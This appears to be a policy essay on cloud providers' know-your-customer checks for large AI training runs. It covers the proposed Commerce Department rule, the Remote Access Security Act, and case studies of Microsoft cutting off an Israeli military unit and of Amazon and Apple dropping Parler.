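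Many in the industry disliked the proposal. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes warnings that honest AI developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks. Some companies said they already had measures against misuse and that more would only add cost. Others wanted the department to drop the disclosure requirements, or at least cover fewer products and providers. i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would cost little and protect customers' privacy, but someone training a model for cyberattacks would sign a false certification.

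The fear of losing customers was reasonable, since a foreign developer can rent chips in many countries. But it is a weaker argument against checking only the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips, because they have fewer providers to choose from. In an earlier round of comments in 2021, commenters had raised a different doubt, that skilled attackers would get past any identity check.

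### After the change of administration

In August 2024 the Department of Commerce's *Spring 2024 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2024) listed the rule among those at the final stage. But on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties of foreign resellers. The identity checks were based on a different order, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, during his first term, so he could have kept that part.

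The Department of Commerce doesn't seem to have finalised its proposed rule on cloud companies' checks on their customers. In a copy from March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as proposed and not enacted. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* describes the new administration's priority as replacing another Biden-era rule, on exports of AI technology, with one that favoured trusted partners.

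The House of Representatives has since addressed chip rental directly, passing the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (eeNews Europe). The bill's Senate supporters argue that the government has no authority to require a licence when someone abroad uses controlled chips over the internet (Office of Senator McCormick (2025)). The bill would grant that authority, but only for uses that the government finds "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

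The bill would still be a large change for cloud companies. For nearly twenty years, these companies have worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A company that must refuse certain foreign customers has to find out who its customers are, so the law would probably lead to identity checks even if it didn't mention them. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

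### What the clouds do by choice

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already gather a lot of information about their customers. In 2021 companies told the Commerce Department that American providers had no uniform practice but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. By 2024, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the information collected by large and small providers could include tax numbers, bank details and identity documents. Providers used it mainly to send bills, prevent fraud and meet existing legal duties.

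As of late 2026, none of the three is known to have announced that it verifies every customer whose training run exceeds a certain size. Microsoft publicly called for such checks in 2023, but as part of a system of regulation. The companies may examine their largest customers closely without saying so, since they need to know who is using chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But a well-funded developer with careless safety practices would easily pass a credit check.

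Cloud companies' published restrictions apply more often to particular products, such as GPT-6 Cyber, than to rented chips. A rented chip can be used for many purposes, and questioning everyone who rents one would annoy thousands of harmless customers. Checking only the very largest customers makes more commercial sense, but a company that does it alone gives them a reason to go elsewhere, and losing them would hurt its business most.

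### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies have enforced their terms by cutting off customers for misuse unrelated to training models. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

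Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft had examined its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but not the customer's content. These records supported parts of the newspapers' account, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

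The records could not show what the stored files contained. Smith credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft could not get itself because of its promises to protect customers' privacy. In May, Microsoft had reported that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company admitted that it could not see everything its customers did. Microsoft had the kind of data that the four-role proposal relies on, but it needed journalists with sources inside the unit to learn what the data meant.

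Microsoft may have known more than this account suggests. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on security for the stored material. The engineers may not have known what the material was, but the work gave Microsoft an opportunity to ask. Smith's explanation justifies not reading the files better than it justifies not questioning the customer.

According to The Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first report, about seven weeks before Microsoft's withdrawal, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If this account is right, the unit had to move its archive and lost some of Microsoft's AI tools, but it kept the recordings.

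Amazon may have been less able to object. Amazon and Google share a large cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Guardian and its partners later reported that the contract bars the companies from cutting off the government for breaking their terms. An important enough customer can therefore negotiate away a cloud company's power to enforce its own rules.

### Parler changes its host and its moderation

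The social network Parler attracted many supporters of President Trump and had few rules about what they could post. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google suspended Parler from its app store on 8 January. Apple gave it 24 hours to submit a plan for moderating posts and removed it the next day. Amazon stopped hosting it on the night of 10 January, which took the service offline.

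Amazon could judge Parler more easily than Microsoft could judge Unit 8200, because most of Parler's posts were public. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way to remove such posts. Parler sued, but on 21 January a judge refused to order Amazon to restore its hosting while the case continued.

Parler returned to the web on 15 February with a smaller American host, SkySilk. Finding a host had taken five weeks, partly because other companies had also refused its business. By then Parler had new guidelines and had promised to screen for threats and incitement, so losing its host may have had some effect on its moderation. SkySilk accepted this version of Parler, but Apple rejected the app again on 25 February, saying that the new guidelines were not enough and that hateful posts were still easy to find.

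Apple let Parler back into its store on 17 May, after Parler added software to detect hate speech. The Washington Post reported that the iPhone app no longer showed posts the software labelled as hate, but that people could still click through to read them on the web or on other phones, where Apple could not enforce its standard.

Amazon's and Apple's refusals had different results because Parler could replace its host but not the App Store. Amazon's did more damage at first because it shut down the service for everyone. But another company's servers could do much the same job, and Parler's users did not need to know whose servers it was using. To offer an iPhone app, Parler had to satisfy Apple, which took four months and a change to the product. Google kept Parler out of its store until September 2022, but Android users could still install the app from Parler's website.
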